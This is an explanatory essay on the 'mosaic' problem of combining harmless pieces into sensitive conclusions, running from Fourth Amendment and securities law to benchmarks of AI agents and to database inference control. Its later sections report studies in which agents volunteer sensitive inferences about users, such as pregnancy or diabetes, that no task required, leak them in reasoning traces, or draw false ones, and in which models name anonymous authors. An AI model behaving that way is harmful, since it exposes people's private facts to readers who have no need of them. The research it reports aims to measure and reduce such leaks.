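The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. Following a car on public roads traditionally did not count as one. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers put a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and used it to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anybody on the road could have seen the car.

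In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the police had attached a GPS device to Antoine Jones's car and recorded its movements for four weeks. Although each trip was visible from the street, the appeals court found that tracking him for the whole month was a search, and cited *Sims* for the idea of a mosaic. The court reasoned that Jones had not actually exposed a month of movements to the public, because the chance of one stranger watching all of them was practically nil. It added that the trips together revealed more than each did alone. For example, weekly visits to a clinic suggest a course of treatment, which a single visit may not.

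The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), although the majority relied on the police physically attaching the device to the car. Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions accepting that long-term tracking could be a search in itself. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion stressed that before computers, following someone for weeks was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, and people reasonably expected them not to.

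In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court adopted this reasoning for records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. It held that getting seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether getting records for a shorter period would be.

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, had set out the objections in a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. Judges traditionally ask whether each step of an investigation was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they must ask whether individually lawful steps together became a search. Kerr pointed out that courts would then have to answer many further questions. How long must the tracking last? Does the count start again if the police pause for a week? Do courts add an hour of GPS tracking to an hour of camera footage, or to what another agency collected? If day 20 turns a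 lawful operation into a search, must the court also exclude the evidence from day 3?

An officer needs those answers before the tracking starts. Kerr thought judges could not supply workable answers. He thought they should keep to the step-by-step method and leave new technologies largely to legislators. His objection resembles Quist's complaint about "substantially complete" inventories.

The latest ruling on location data is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to hand over data about every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. The data came from Location History, a service that records a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The police narrowed the list in stages to three people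 and learned their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government, which argued that two hours of data was too little to reveal much about a person's life. The Supreme Court majority rejected this argument because two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and the police can choose any two hours from a record of everything. It also refused on principle to set a minimum, reasoning that an officer who barely opens a front door and sees only the rug has still searched the house.

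By setting no minimum duration, the majority in effect made Kerr's questions about duration unnecessary. In a footnote, the Supreme Court asked what would happen if the limit were six hours and an officer requested data from 6 a.m. to noon, then again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Without a minimum, courts don't have to decide how to count those hours. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* therefore suggests that the decision may in practice end the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law.

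That is probably right for location data held by phone and technology companies, but the idea has changed form more than it has disappeared. *Maynard* resembles classification by compilation, since it protects a collection whose parts are open. *Chatrie* is closer to the mosaic theory in secrecy cases because it protects even a small piece, largely because of the database the police take it from. The older question remains where each piece really is public. *Chatrie* does not settle, for example, whether collecting a thousand photographs of a car taken by a city's traffic cameras on open roads is a search.

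In dissent, Alito replied that the majority had only moved the problem of where to draw the line. Bank records, shopping histories and payment logs can be as revealing as location data, but under older cases police may obtain them without a warrant because the customer gave the information to a company. The dissent also noted that Google had since changed Location History so that this kind of geofence request no longer works. The majority in Chatrie held that there was a search but left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so the ruling does not establish that the search was unlawful.

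### Can the government buy what it would need a warrant to demand?

Brokers also sell location data collected by apps, along with browsing histories, purchase records and other data. US agencies maintain that *Carpenter* restricts them only when they compel a company to produce records, and that they may buy the same kind of information without a warrant.

This practice became part of a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives both positions. Claude was already running on classified military systems under a contract that prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

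Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He said AI could then "assemble this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". This is the mosaic argument in almost the same terms the government uses in FOIA cases. The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no further restriction was necessary because the law and the department's policies already barred mass surveillance of Americans.

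Both statements can be true, since the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. The disagreement is therefore about whether the way the government acquires data should determine what it may do with the combined data. Just Security argues that it should not. It reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day.

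The wording of *Chatrie* can support either side of the dispute over whether the government conducts a search when it buys location data. The majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" such data, which suggests compulsion, but also that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" the data, which could cover a purchase. The Court did not have to resolve the question because Google had handed over the data under a warrant.

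The government's position has a practical logic. If a broker will sell a database to any advertiser or foreign intelligence service, a rule that stops only US agencies from buying it protects nobody from those other buyers. But unlike an advertiser, the government can arrest people or put them on a watchlist. The government also concedes in its own rules that aggregation matters. Under a 2024 policy framework for intelligence agencies, a purchased dataset can count as sensitive if it shows the "pattern of life" of more than a minimal number of Americans over an extended period. Each agency decides for itself whether its data meets that test.

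Intelligence analysts combined purchased datasets long before language models existed, mostly by matching identifiers, such as a phone number that appeared in two tables. Language models can also link records by the content and style of someone's writing, and can process reports and transcripts that nobody has sorted into columns. An analyst can start with a trait, such as a political opinion, and ask who in the data seems to share it. The answers may be wrong, and Just Security warns that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one.

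The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up, and a similar bill is pending. The Pentagon has moved to exclude Anthropic from defence contracts by designating it a supply-chain risk. It also announced in May 2026 that it had agreed with eight other companies to use their AI on its classified networks. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August.

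### Why may an analyst trade on a mosaic?

Securities law treats piecing information together as useful work. It generally forbids trading on material, non-public information if the trader or their source owed someone a duty to keep it confidential. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. But an analyst may combine public facts with immaterial non-public ones and trade on the conclusion, even if that conclusion is material and nobody else has reached it.

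The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, confirmed this in 2000 when it adopted Regulation FD, a rule against companies giving important news to selected investors first. A company may tell an analyst an immaterial fact even if that fact completes a material mosaic without the company's knowledge. The rationale is that analysts make share prices more accurate, and few would do the research if they had to give away the results.

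A single material, confidential fact can make a trade illegal, even if the rest of the research behind it is legitimate. At the 2011 trial of hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, his lawyers argued that the fund's trades came from a mosaic of research. Prosecutors played recordings of phone calls in which insiders passed on confidential news, and the jury convicted Rajaratnam on all 14 counts.

It can also be hard to tell which pieces are immaterial. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of merger talks depends on the merger's probability and size. Suppose a merger would raise the company's share price by 40%. The invoice alone raises the probability from 2% to about 11%, which makes the shares worth roughly 3.6% more to someone who has seen it. Many investors would consider that important, so the invoice may be material by itself even though the merger remains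 unlikely.

The mosaic theory would not protect the employee in the merger example, because all four records belong to the employer and the employee owes the company a duty not to use them for private profit. An outside analyst who reached the same conclusion from public flight data and a conversation about an immaterial detail might trade legally. The law would distinguish the two cases by where the information came from.

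### Does AI strengthen the case for withholding?

Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, considers what a rival government could do with documents that US agencies have released with parts blacked out. Language models learn by predicting missing or following text, so a rival could use one to try to predict a redacted passage from the text on either side. The size of the black box also shows roughly how long the passage is. Russia and China could train a model on stolen documents, official releases and their own assessments. The most useful training material would be pairs of redacted and full versions of the same document.

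Klein, who used to chair a federal privacy oversight board, adds that a rival can keep a document and try again with each better model. Judges who defer to an agency's prediction about an adversary are therefore deferring to a prediction about future adversaries as well. Many guesses would be wrong, but human analysts could check the promising ones. (Experiments have since measured how well models recover redacted text.)

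*Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, applies the mosaic concern to FOIA itself. Simmons argues that Congress designed the law for paper, but agencies now release data in bulk that AI can combine. The thesis pays particular attention to the "blind requester" principle, under which people need not explain why they want a record. According to HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, the concern is that someone can make large or strategic requests and combine the results over time.

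The district judge in the Army case had worried about much the same scheme. The scheme is easier now, because software can write the requests as well as combine the answers. But asking requesters for their reasons would do little to stop it. A foreign agent can lie or use an intermediary, while an honest reporter may not want to tell an agency what the story is about. Once an agency has released a record to anyone, it can't control who reads it next.

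Klein accepts the danger but rejects a sharp reduction in transparency as "deeply misguided", since intelligence agencies depend on public trust. Klein instead suggests that agencies test a release against language models before publishing it. To hide the length of missing text in new documents, they could also replace black boxes with short descriptions in square brackets, as Canadian oversight bodies do. Klein considers publishing summaries instead of redacted originals, but expects the public would not trust them.

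The transparency objection is that FOIA already delivers little, and an agency that can cite AI as a reason to refuse requests has one more way to keep embarrassing records closed. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) notes that the plan might also lead the government to withhold more.

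AI also raises the value of disclosure, because the tools that help a rival combine 10,000 released pages can help a reporter find a contract that was never put out to tender. If courts count only the greater risk, the mosaic argument will grow stronger every year, even if the records don't change, until it covers nearly everything. A 2016 law gives judges a basis for resisting that expansion. In most cases, an agency can use a FOIA exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

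AI could also help with Pozen's complaint that nobody can falsify a mosaic claim. An agency that fears what a record would reveal when combined with related public material can give a model both, then run it again without the record. If the protected conclusion appears only in the first run, the agency has evidence it can show a judge in private. If the conclusion appears in both runs, withholding the record protects little. If it appears in neither, the agency may still be right to fear a better model or a requester with inside knowledge, but it should have to explain which it fears and why.

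## How often do AI agents reveal conclusions that no single source contains?

AI agents very often reveal conclusions that no single source contains if they have the necessary information and nobody has told them to hold back. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TOP-Bench, a test for AI agents that can call several tools, such as a calendar, a payment record or a company directory. In the revised version, six models completed 98.0% of their tasks and revealed a sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases, although no task required them to reveal it.

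The second figure is a leakage rate, the share of test cases in which a system discloses the protected conclusion. A similar experiment with a stricter definition of disclosure found rates between 5.9% and 22.9%. Much of the gap comes from how each team built its cases and what it counted as disclosure.

### Three conditions for a test case

Every case in TOP-Bench includes the results of six tools and must meet three conditions. The conclusion must be sensitive, which the researchers check against a library of norms from privacy regulation. No single tool result may support the conclusion, but some combination of two or more must. The number of necessary sources is the size of the smallest such combination, which ranges from two to five.

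The compilation rule in Executive Order 13526 also requires that no single item reveal the conclusion. It combines the other two conditions into one requirement, that the information the items reveal together warrant classification.

Under the order, an official decides what is sensitive and must be able to describe the damage, while TOP-Bench relies on a written library. The official can classify a file that merely puts the revealing items side by side, but TOP-Bench counts a leak only if the answer states or strongly implies the conclusion. An agent that copied every clue into its answer without connecting them might therefore pass the benchmark.

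TOP-Bench specifies neither the order nor how strong the evidence must be before it "supports" a conclusion. In the merger example, three records are necessary if support means a probability above 50%, but four are necessary if it means above 80%.

### An expense report that reveals a pregnancy

Qiao and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent that infers an undisclosed pregnancy from harmless fragments. The same could happen with an expense report. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize last month's spending for their manager. The company card shows two taxi fares to 40 Mill Street, where a business directory lists an antenatal clinic. The employee's calendar has a private appointment on the morning of each ride. The agent writes that it left out two fares because they were for antenatal appointments.

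The card record shows only an address, the directory contains nothing about the employee, and private appointments are common. Together they point to a pregnancy, which is legally protected health information. The task didn't require this information, since the agent could have written that two fares were personal.

Some of the real test cases are more mechanical. In one case, a tool returns a coded marker and a second tool returns the legend that explains it, so anyone with both can look up the answer. The taxi fares leave room for doubt because the employee may have been accompanying a friend.

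The first version of TOP-Bench tested whether models notice such alternatives. In each of its 210 pairs of cases, one case contained the clues to a private fact, and the other added an innocent explanation, such as a patient profile that names the user's father. Eight models drew the private conclusion, or flagged a risk that did not exist, in 32.86% of the cases with an innocent explanation. An agent can therefore do harm by spreading a false conclusion as well as by disclosing a true one.

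### What the six models did

The revised TOP-Bench has 1,000 synthetic cases, each with an ordinary request and six candidate tools. Two to five tools return necessary pieces, and the rest return irrelevant material. In the first stage, the model chooses which tools to use. In the second, it reads results that the researchers prepared in advance and writes its answer. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4, and switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible. All are now at least a generation behind the best public models.

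Another language model judged whether each answer completed the task and whether it disclosed the conclusion. A second model checked the judgments, and the researchers added a human audit. The model judging disclosure did not see the tool results, so it could not fill gaps in an answer with evidence a reader would not have.

| Necessary sources | Leakage rate | Cases leaked by all six models | Cases leaked by no model |
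|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.7% | 137 of 250 | 11 of 250 |
| 3 | 91.0% | 192 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| 4 | 91.3% | 192 of 250 | 5 of 250 |
| 5 | 93.4% | 209 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

All six models leaked the conclusion in the same 730 cases, and there were only 20 cases in which none did. Switching from one of these models to another would therefore have protected few of the conclusions.

Leakage rises with the number of necessary sources, which is surprising because a conclusion that needs five pieces ought to be harder to reach than one that needs two. Qiao and colleagues checked whether the models were choosing the wrong tools in some cases, and found almost no correlation between the number of necessary sources and the accuracy of the choice. The models may instead be responding to the share of the material that supports the conclusion. Each case has six tools, so a case with two necessary sources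 has four irrelevant results to distract the model, while a case with five has only one. A test that kept the number of irrelevant results constant would settle this.

The models did not clearly leak less when disclosure could do more harm. Qiao and colleagues used a model to help sort the cases by potential harm. The leakage rate was 93.3% for the least serious group, 87.4% for the middle group and 87.9% for the most serious group, which contained only 59 cases.

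### Leaks in the reasoning trace

Some models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Qiao and colleagues turned reasoning on for four of the six models and judged the traces and answers separately. The final answers leaked the sensitive conclusion in 81.4% of cases, and the traces leaked it in 82.4%. In 11.0% of cases, the conclusion appeared only in the trace.

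By subtraction, about 71.4% of cases leaked in both the trace and the final answer, and 10.0% leaked only in the final answer. A company that checked only final answers would miss the 11.0% that leaked only in the trace, which matters if anyone can read the traces. Checking only the traces, to catch a conclusion before it reached the user, would miss the 10.0%. A trace is itself output and need not record everything that led to the answer.

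It is less clear whether reasoning makes leaks more likely. The 81.4% can't be compared directly with the 88.6%, because two models are missing from the later test. In the first version, the reasoning variant of the larger Qwen3 model leaked in 94.76% of cases and the ordinary variant in 80.95%. Qiao and colleagues called this an "Intelligence-Privacy Paradox", but the evidence for it comes mostly from this one pair of models. The smaller Qwen3 model showed no such effect, with 89.52% for the reasoning variant and 90.95% for the ordinary one.

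### What prompts and training can change

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to reveal such conclusions. In the first version, Qiao and colleagues added three principles to the models' instructions: use as little data as possible, do not infer sensitive conclusions from harmless fragments, and check the output for private information. The average leakage rate fell from 90.24% to 46.58%, and false inferences in the innocent cases fell from 32.86% to 21.05%.

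The effect varied greatly between models. The smaller ordinary Qwen3 model still leaked in 80.95% of cases, while the larger reasoning model went from the worst of the eight to the best, at 23.53%. That suggests a capable model can follow a privacy rule as readily as it can connect clues. The 23.53% figure deserves some caution because no whole number of leaks in 210 cases produces it (49 would be 23.33% and 50 would be 23.81%). The researchers apparently scored this model on fewer cases than the others. The first version also did not measure task completion, so a model could have improved its score by saying less.

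The instruction also named the behaviour that the test measured. A company can write such an instruction only if it foresees the problem, although a general rule against sensitive inferences spares it from listing every conclusion in advance.

Developers can also train a model to avoid these leaks instead of relying on instructions. Qiao and colleagues built a training set called TOP-Align from the TOP-Bench cases and the models' answers to them. A model first learns from 1,500 answers that complete a task safely, then learns to prefer the safe answer in each of 1,800 pairs. Of the rejected answers, 845 leak the conclusion, 569 repeat private details the task did not need, and 386 refuse a task that the model could have done safely. The refusals are important because a model trained only to avoid leaks could learn to refuse everything.

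Because the training set reuses TOP-Bench, the researchers needed 500 new cases to test the effect of training. Before training, Qwen3-32B leaked in 78.4% of the new cases, compared with 88.7% of the originals. Any gain has to be measured from the lower figure, because using the higher one would overstate the effect of training by about ten points. Training reduced a related kind of leak in *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), where leakage through a small model's search queries fell from 34.0% to 6.5% while its accuracy improved.

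### How far the 88.6% applies to ordinary use

The ten-point difference between the two sets is also a reason for caution about the headline figure. The new cases share less wording with the sensitive conclusion, and their evidence is more indirect, so some of the leakage in the main test may come from clues that nearly state the conclusion. Real office records are likely to be even less direct, because they were not written to lead anyone to a conclusion.

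A larger limitation is that the researchers built every case to contain a sensitive conclusion. TOP-Bench measures how often models disclose such a conclusion when it is available, but not how often real requests make one available. A company would need both rates to estimate how often its assistant leaks. Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 requests a day. If one request in 1,000 brings together the pieces of a sensitive conclusion, the TOP-Bench rate implies about 44 leaks a day. If one in 100,000 does, it implies about one leak every two days.

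*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates from a similar test. MemJoin has 288 synthetic cases in which a user talks to an assistant several times. In one conversation the user mentions the date of an appointment, and in another the code used to book it. A public directory entry in a third shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Later, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list. The assistant leaks if it says that the user is attending counselling at that clinic on that date.

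The leakage rate was between 5.9% and 13.9% with six different memory systems, which store notes from earlier conversations and fetch some of them later. It was 22.9% when the model received the full text of every conversation. No single conversation supported the conclusion in either setup.

Several differences from TOP-Bench lower the rate. The main results come from one small model, which had a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. An answer counted only if it gave the service, place and date and tied them to the right person, and a case counted only if at least two of three attempts produced such an answer. If an assistant told a user's landlord about the counselling but left out the date, the answer would not have counted. The model also completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks with the memory systems, partly because some tasks required it to leave out unrelated personal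 details, so some conclusions may have stayed private because the model was not very good.

Model ability can't fully explain the results, though, because leakage from retrieved memories never exceeded 20.1% with other models, some more than three times as large. Together, the two experiments suggest that the rate depends heavily on the instructions, how direct the clues are and how a leak is defined. Neither 88.6% nor 5.9% should therefore be treated as the rate for AI agents in general.

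MemJoin helps to show that leakage depends on how easily the model can tell that different conversations concern the same person. Yang and colleagues made this harder by replacing the names and codes that the conversations had in common, while leaving the service, place and date visible. In the 207 cases they compared, leakage from the full conversations fell from 25.6% to 8.7%, although a filter that searches for sensitive words would have found the same words before and after the change. The change also made the model less helpful on tasks that depended on the content of the conversations.

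The researchers also compared a more detailed privacy instruction with a filter on the output. The instruction reduced leakage from 11.1% to 5.9% with one memory system, but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with another. The filter, a separate model that could delete passages or block an answer, reduced leakage almost to zero with both memory systems. However, the researchers specified for the filter what each task permitted, which an ordinary company would have to work out for itself.

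### Is it a leak to tell users about themselves?

TOP-Bench's leakage score records whether an answer conveys the conclusion, regardless of who reads it, so some of the leaks it counts could be harmless to the person who asked. The employee who asked for the expense report, for example, already knows about the pregnancy, so a private reply that mentions antenatal appointments tells them nothing new. The same sentence would reveal the pregnancy if the agent sent it straight to the manager, who has power over the employee's job.

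A private reply can still cause harm. The employee may forward it without reading it closely, or a colleague may see the screen. The agent may also conclude something the user does not know, for example that their symptoms and prescriptions suggest a serious illness. The objection in that case is mainly that software they asked to sort receipts has given them alarming and possibly false news, and less that information has escaped. A user who asked about the symptoms might want the same conclusion.

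Privacy researchers often use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information flows appropriately if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes from this theory that an agent can violate privacy by sending accurate data to the wrong recipient. The survey also distinguishes between conclusions that a reader can draw from a single response and conclusions that require combining several responses, perhaps from different agents.

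On this view, an agent can't decide whether a conclusion is safe to write until it knows who will read it. That is easy in a private chat but harder when the agent saves a summary to a shared folder, which people who join the company next year may also read.

In *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five recent models acted as personal assistants and answered routine requests from outsiders, such as a travel coordinator asking about a hotel booking. The assistant's memory held records pointing to a sensitive fact about its user, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The task never required the assistant to act on that fact. A separate model played a curious recipient and guessed what was private about the user from the reply alone.

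The assistants often revealed the fact without stating it. In one reply, the assistant asked the coordinator for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator could guess from these requests that the traveller had diabetes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without giving the reason.

They then added an instruction to include only the personal details that the recipient needed. With this instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact, but one of the recipient's three guesses was still correct in 25.2% of cases. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the fact in less than 1% of cases, and the recipient guessed it in about 16%. The revised TOP-Bench tests similar instructions, one limiting the answer to what the task needs and another to what suits the recipient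 and purpose.

The researchers adjusted these rates for lucky guesses by running the same requests without the sensitive records and subtracting the share that the recipient still got right. But they collected five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the fact, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

In InferPriv, unlike in TOP-Bench, the recipient draws the conclusion by combining clues the assistant supplies. Most of the records named the condition outright, so the assistant often had nothing to work out. When the researchers removed the names of the conditions from the records, the recipient's first guess was right almost as often (20.6% of cases compared with 21.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol). A control that looks for a forbidden conclusion in the output would miss this kind of disclosure. It would pass the reply about the refrigerator, because the coordinator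 draws the conclusion only after reading the reply.

### From personal traits to names

Researchers came to these problems late. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% were about either models leaking training data, mainly through memorisation (48.4%), or the direct exposure of users' conversations (43.6%). The second group includes work on encryption and on training models without collecting everyone's data in one place. Only 5.8% were about inferring personal traits, and 2.0% were about leaks through agents and the material they read. Just 0.2%, or about three papers, were about gathering scattered public facts about a person.

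The smallest of these numbers are uncertain because a language model sorted the papers, and it misclassified about 4% of a sample that a person checked. A few errors could double or halve a category of three papers, but they could not overturn the 92% majority. The share of papers also doesn't show which problem harms the most people, since encryption is a mature field with many researchers, while agents that read a person's email and calendar are recent.

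One early exception was a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues. According to Mireshghallah and Li, it showed that language models could infer traits such as a writer's location or occupation from ordinary text that did not state them. A skilled investigator could often have done the same, but the models lowered the cost. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue the same about their own results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

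Lermen and colleagues had an AI agent infer people's names rather than their traits. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real identities on LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and access to the web. The agent correctly named 226 users, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers conclude that "practical obscurity," a phrase the Supreme Court applied to criminal records in 1989, no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms.

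The researchers also caution that these users were easier to find than most. People who link their profile to their real name have little reason to hide their employer or home town. The agent did less well on a harder test, which used interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The publisher had removed some identifying details from the interviews. The agent named 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, although the researchers could not verify every match.

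An agent that searches the web combines sources, much as in TOP-Bench. A model can also identify people from a single text by using knowledge from its training. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared how well models and human researchers could name the author of a short anonymous scientific text. The humans were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, removed the search engine and the list of candidates as well. They asked Claude Fable 5.2 who wrote each of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, giving it only the review. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It named the right person for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments,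 and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

The results depend on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify any of 91 stories by authors it labeled as unfamiliar. But a model that is sometimes wrong can still be useful to an attacker if its confidence indicates which answers are likely to be right. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct.

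This complicates the condition that no single source may support the conclusion. A conference organiser in 2020 could reasonably have believed that an unsigned review did not identify its author. A model that has read the author's other papers can identify the author from the review alone, so the review would no longer qualify as a harmless piece in a test like TOP-Bench. An anonymous staff survey presents the same difficulty if the company's assistant can also read signed emails, which supply the writing samples a model needs.

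Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts does not remove them from models that have already learned from them. Asking an AI to rewrite a text only partly hides who wrote it, because the subject matter and opinions still point to the author.

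## Why do permissions on individual documents not prevent this?

Permissions control which documents a person can open, but a conclusion derived from those documents isn't written in any of them. In an ordinary computer system, each file has a list of the people or groups who may read or change it. When someone requests a file, the software checks whether the list allows that person to take that action, regardless of what else the person has opened.

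In the merger example, this method correctly lets the assistant fetch each of the four records, because all staff may read them. Suppose the company also has a board memo about the merger that only 12 people may open. The software will keep the memo out of the employee's search results, but the assistant will still write the memo's main point by combining the four records.

### Whose permissions should an assistant use?

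An assistant can search with the user's permissions or with its own. Paul Stachour, a security researcher at Honeywell, described the same choice for databases at a 1989 workshop summarised in *Research Directions in Database Security, II* (Lunt, 1990). A process can run "in the name of" a user, with only that user's permissions, or "on behalf of" users, with its own, usually wider, permissions. Most databases at the time worked the second way. Stachour preferred the first because it gives each process as little access as possible and makes it clear who did what.

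The same advice makes sense for AI assistants. If an assistant can open everything, one filtering mistake could show the board memo to any employee. Searching with the employee's own permissions removes that risk, but the assistant can still infer the merger from documents the employee is allowed to open.

In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) make the general point that every component of an assistant can pass its own privacy check while the whole system still exposes something private. They argue for this but report no measurements of their own. They conclude that auditors should examine individual answers and also whole series of interactions, including what the assistant retrieves and passes to other tools.

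### Two harmless totals and one private donation

Database researchers encountered this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to let people query a census or similar records without revealing information about any individual. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) pointed out that an operating system can check each access separately, whereas a database must take into account the answers it has already given the user.

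One example is a database of nine political donors. For each query, it reveals only the total given by three donors who have something in common, such as an industry or a region. Someone who already knows that donor 1 gave $60,000 needs just two queries to find out what donor 6 gave.

| Query | Donors included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar industry | 4, 5 and 6 | $120,000 |
| Northeast | 1, 4 and 5 | $90,000 |

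Donors 4 and 5 are in both groups, so they cancel out when the user subtracts one total from the other:

donor 6 = $120,000 − $90,000 + $60,000 = $90,000

Both queries obey the rule, and neither total reveals an individual donation. The database will answer 12 such queries altogether, and someone with no inside knowledge can calculate all nine donations from the 12 totals.

Dobkin and colleagues proved that a database can prevent this by limiting how many queries a user makes and how much they overlap. Suppose each query covers *k* people, any two queries have at most *r* people in common, and the user already knows *l* of the values. To work out one more value, the user needs at least this many queries:

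1 + (*k* − *l* − 1) / *r*

For groups of 100 and a user who knows nothing in advance, that means at least 11 queries if any two groups may share up to ten people, and at least 100 if they may share only one. A database that allowed an overlap of ten and limited each user to ten queries would be safe from a single user. But it would have to remember every query, and two users who shared their results would have 20 queries between them.

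This guarantee requires a database that contains fixed numbers and answers only one kind of question. No such formula exists for office records, because nobody can say in advance how much an invoice contributes to every conclusion someone might draw from it.

### The inference and aggregation problems

In the 1980s, researchers began to design databases that held secret and unclassified data together, and described two related problems. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues define both in *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center. The inference problem is that users can deduce secret information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem is what classification by compilation is meant to solve.

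The merger example is a case of inference. The usual example of aggregation, which Teresa Lunt discussed in 1989, is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is unclassified. The two problems overlap because the agency probably classifies the book for what a reader could infer from it, such as the number of staff in each office.

Like the Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 bulletin, Dorothy Denning distinguished broadly two kinds of aggregation. Either the link between pieces of information is sensitive, such as the one between an employee's name and salary, or the quantity of information is, as in the telephone book. A designer can protect a link by putting names and salaries in separate open tables and the key that matches them in a restricted third table. Ashby and colleagues considered this fairly straightforward but found no general solution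 for quantity.

Even the protection for links is fragile. In a workshop paper by Thomas Garvey, Lunt and Mark Stickel in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), a designer adds each employee's start date to the open salary table. People often know when a colleague joined. If only one person started on 3 March, anyone who remembers that person's start date can find the row and read the salary without access to the restricted table.

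Software that checked only the database would miss this, because the database doesn't record that colleagues remember start dates. In the same collection, Sushil Jajodia calls it impossible to determine precisely what a user "knows". Many researchers therefore assumed that users knew only what was in the database, which made the problem manageable but left out much of what a real adversary would use. That assumption is even less realistic for an AI assistant, because the model also has everything it learned in training.

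Permissions on individual items can work if officials can list the dangerous combinations. T. Y. Lin developed a method for finding a few items to restrict so that nobody can collect a complete dangerous set from the open ones. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, four dangerous sets are drawn from ten items, and restricting two of the items leaves all four sets incomplete. Lin's method is similar to Quist's advice to protect the key item, but it doesn't help with a combination that nobody has listed.

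### What a person has already read

Financial firms have long had a rule that takes earlier reading into account. An analyst who has seen one client's confidential plans must not advise that client's competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this rule into a mathematical model for computer systems.

The system groups files by company and puts competing companies into the same conflict class. A new analyst may open any company's files. Once they open a file about Oil Company A, they can't open any about Oil Company B, but they can still open a bank's files. The computer keeps a table of which files each user has opened. It grants a new request only if every file the user has already opened either concerns the same company as the requested file or belongs to a different conflict class.

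Two analysts with the same job can therefore end up with different access because they made different first choices. If one falls ill, a manager must check what a colleague has already read before giving that colleague the same access.

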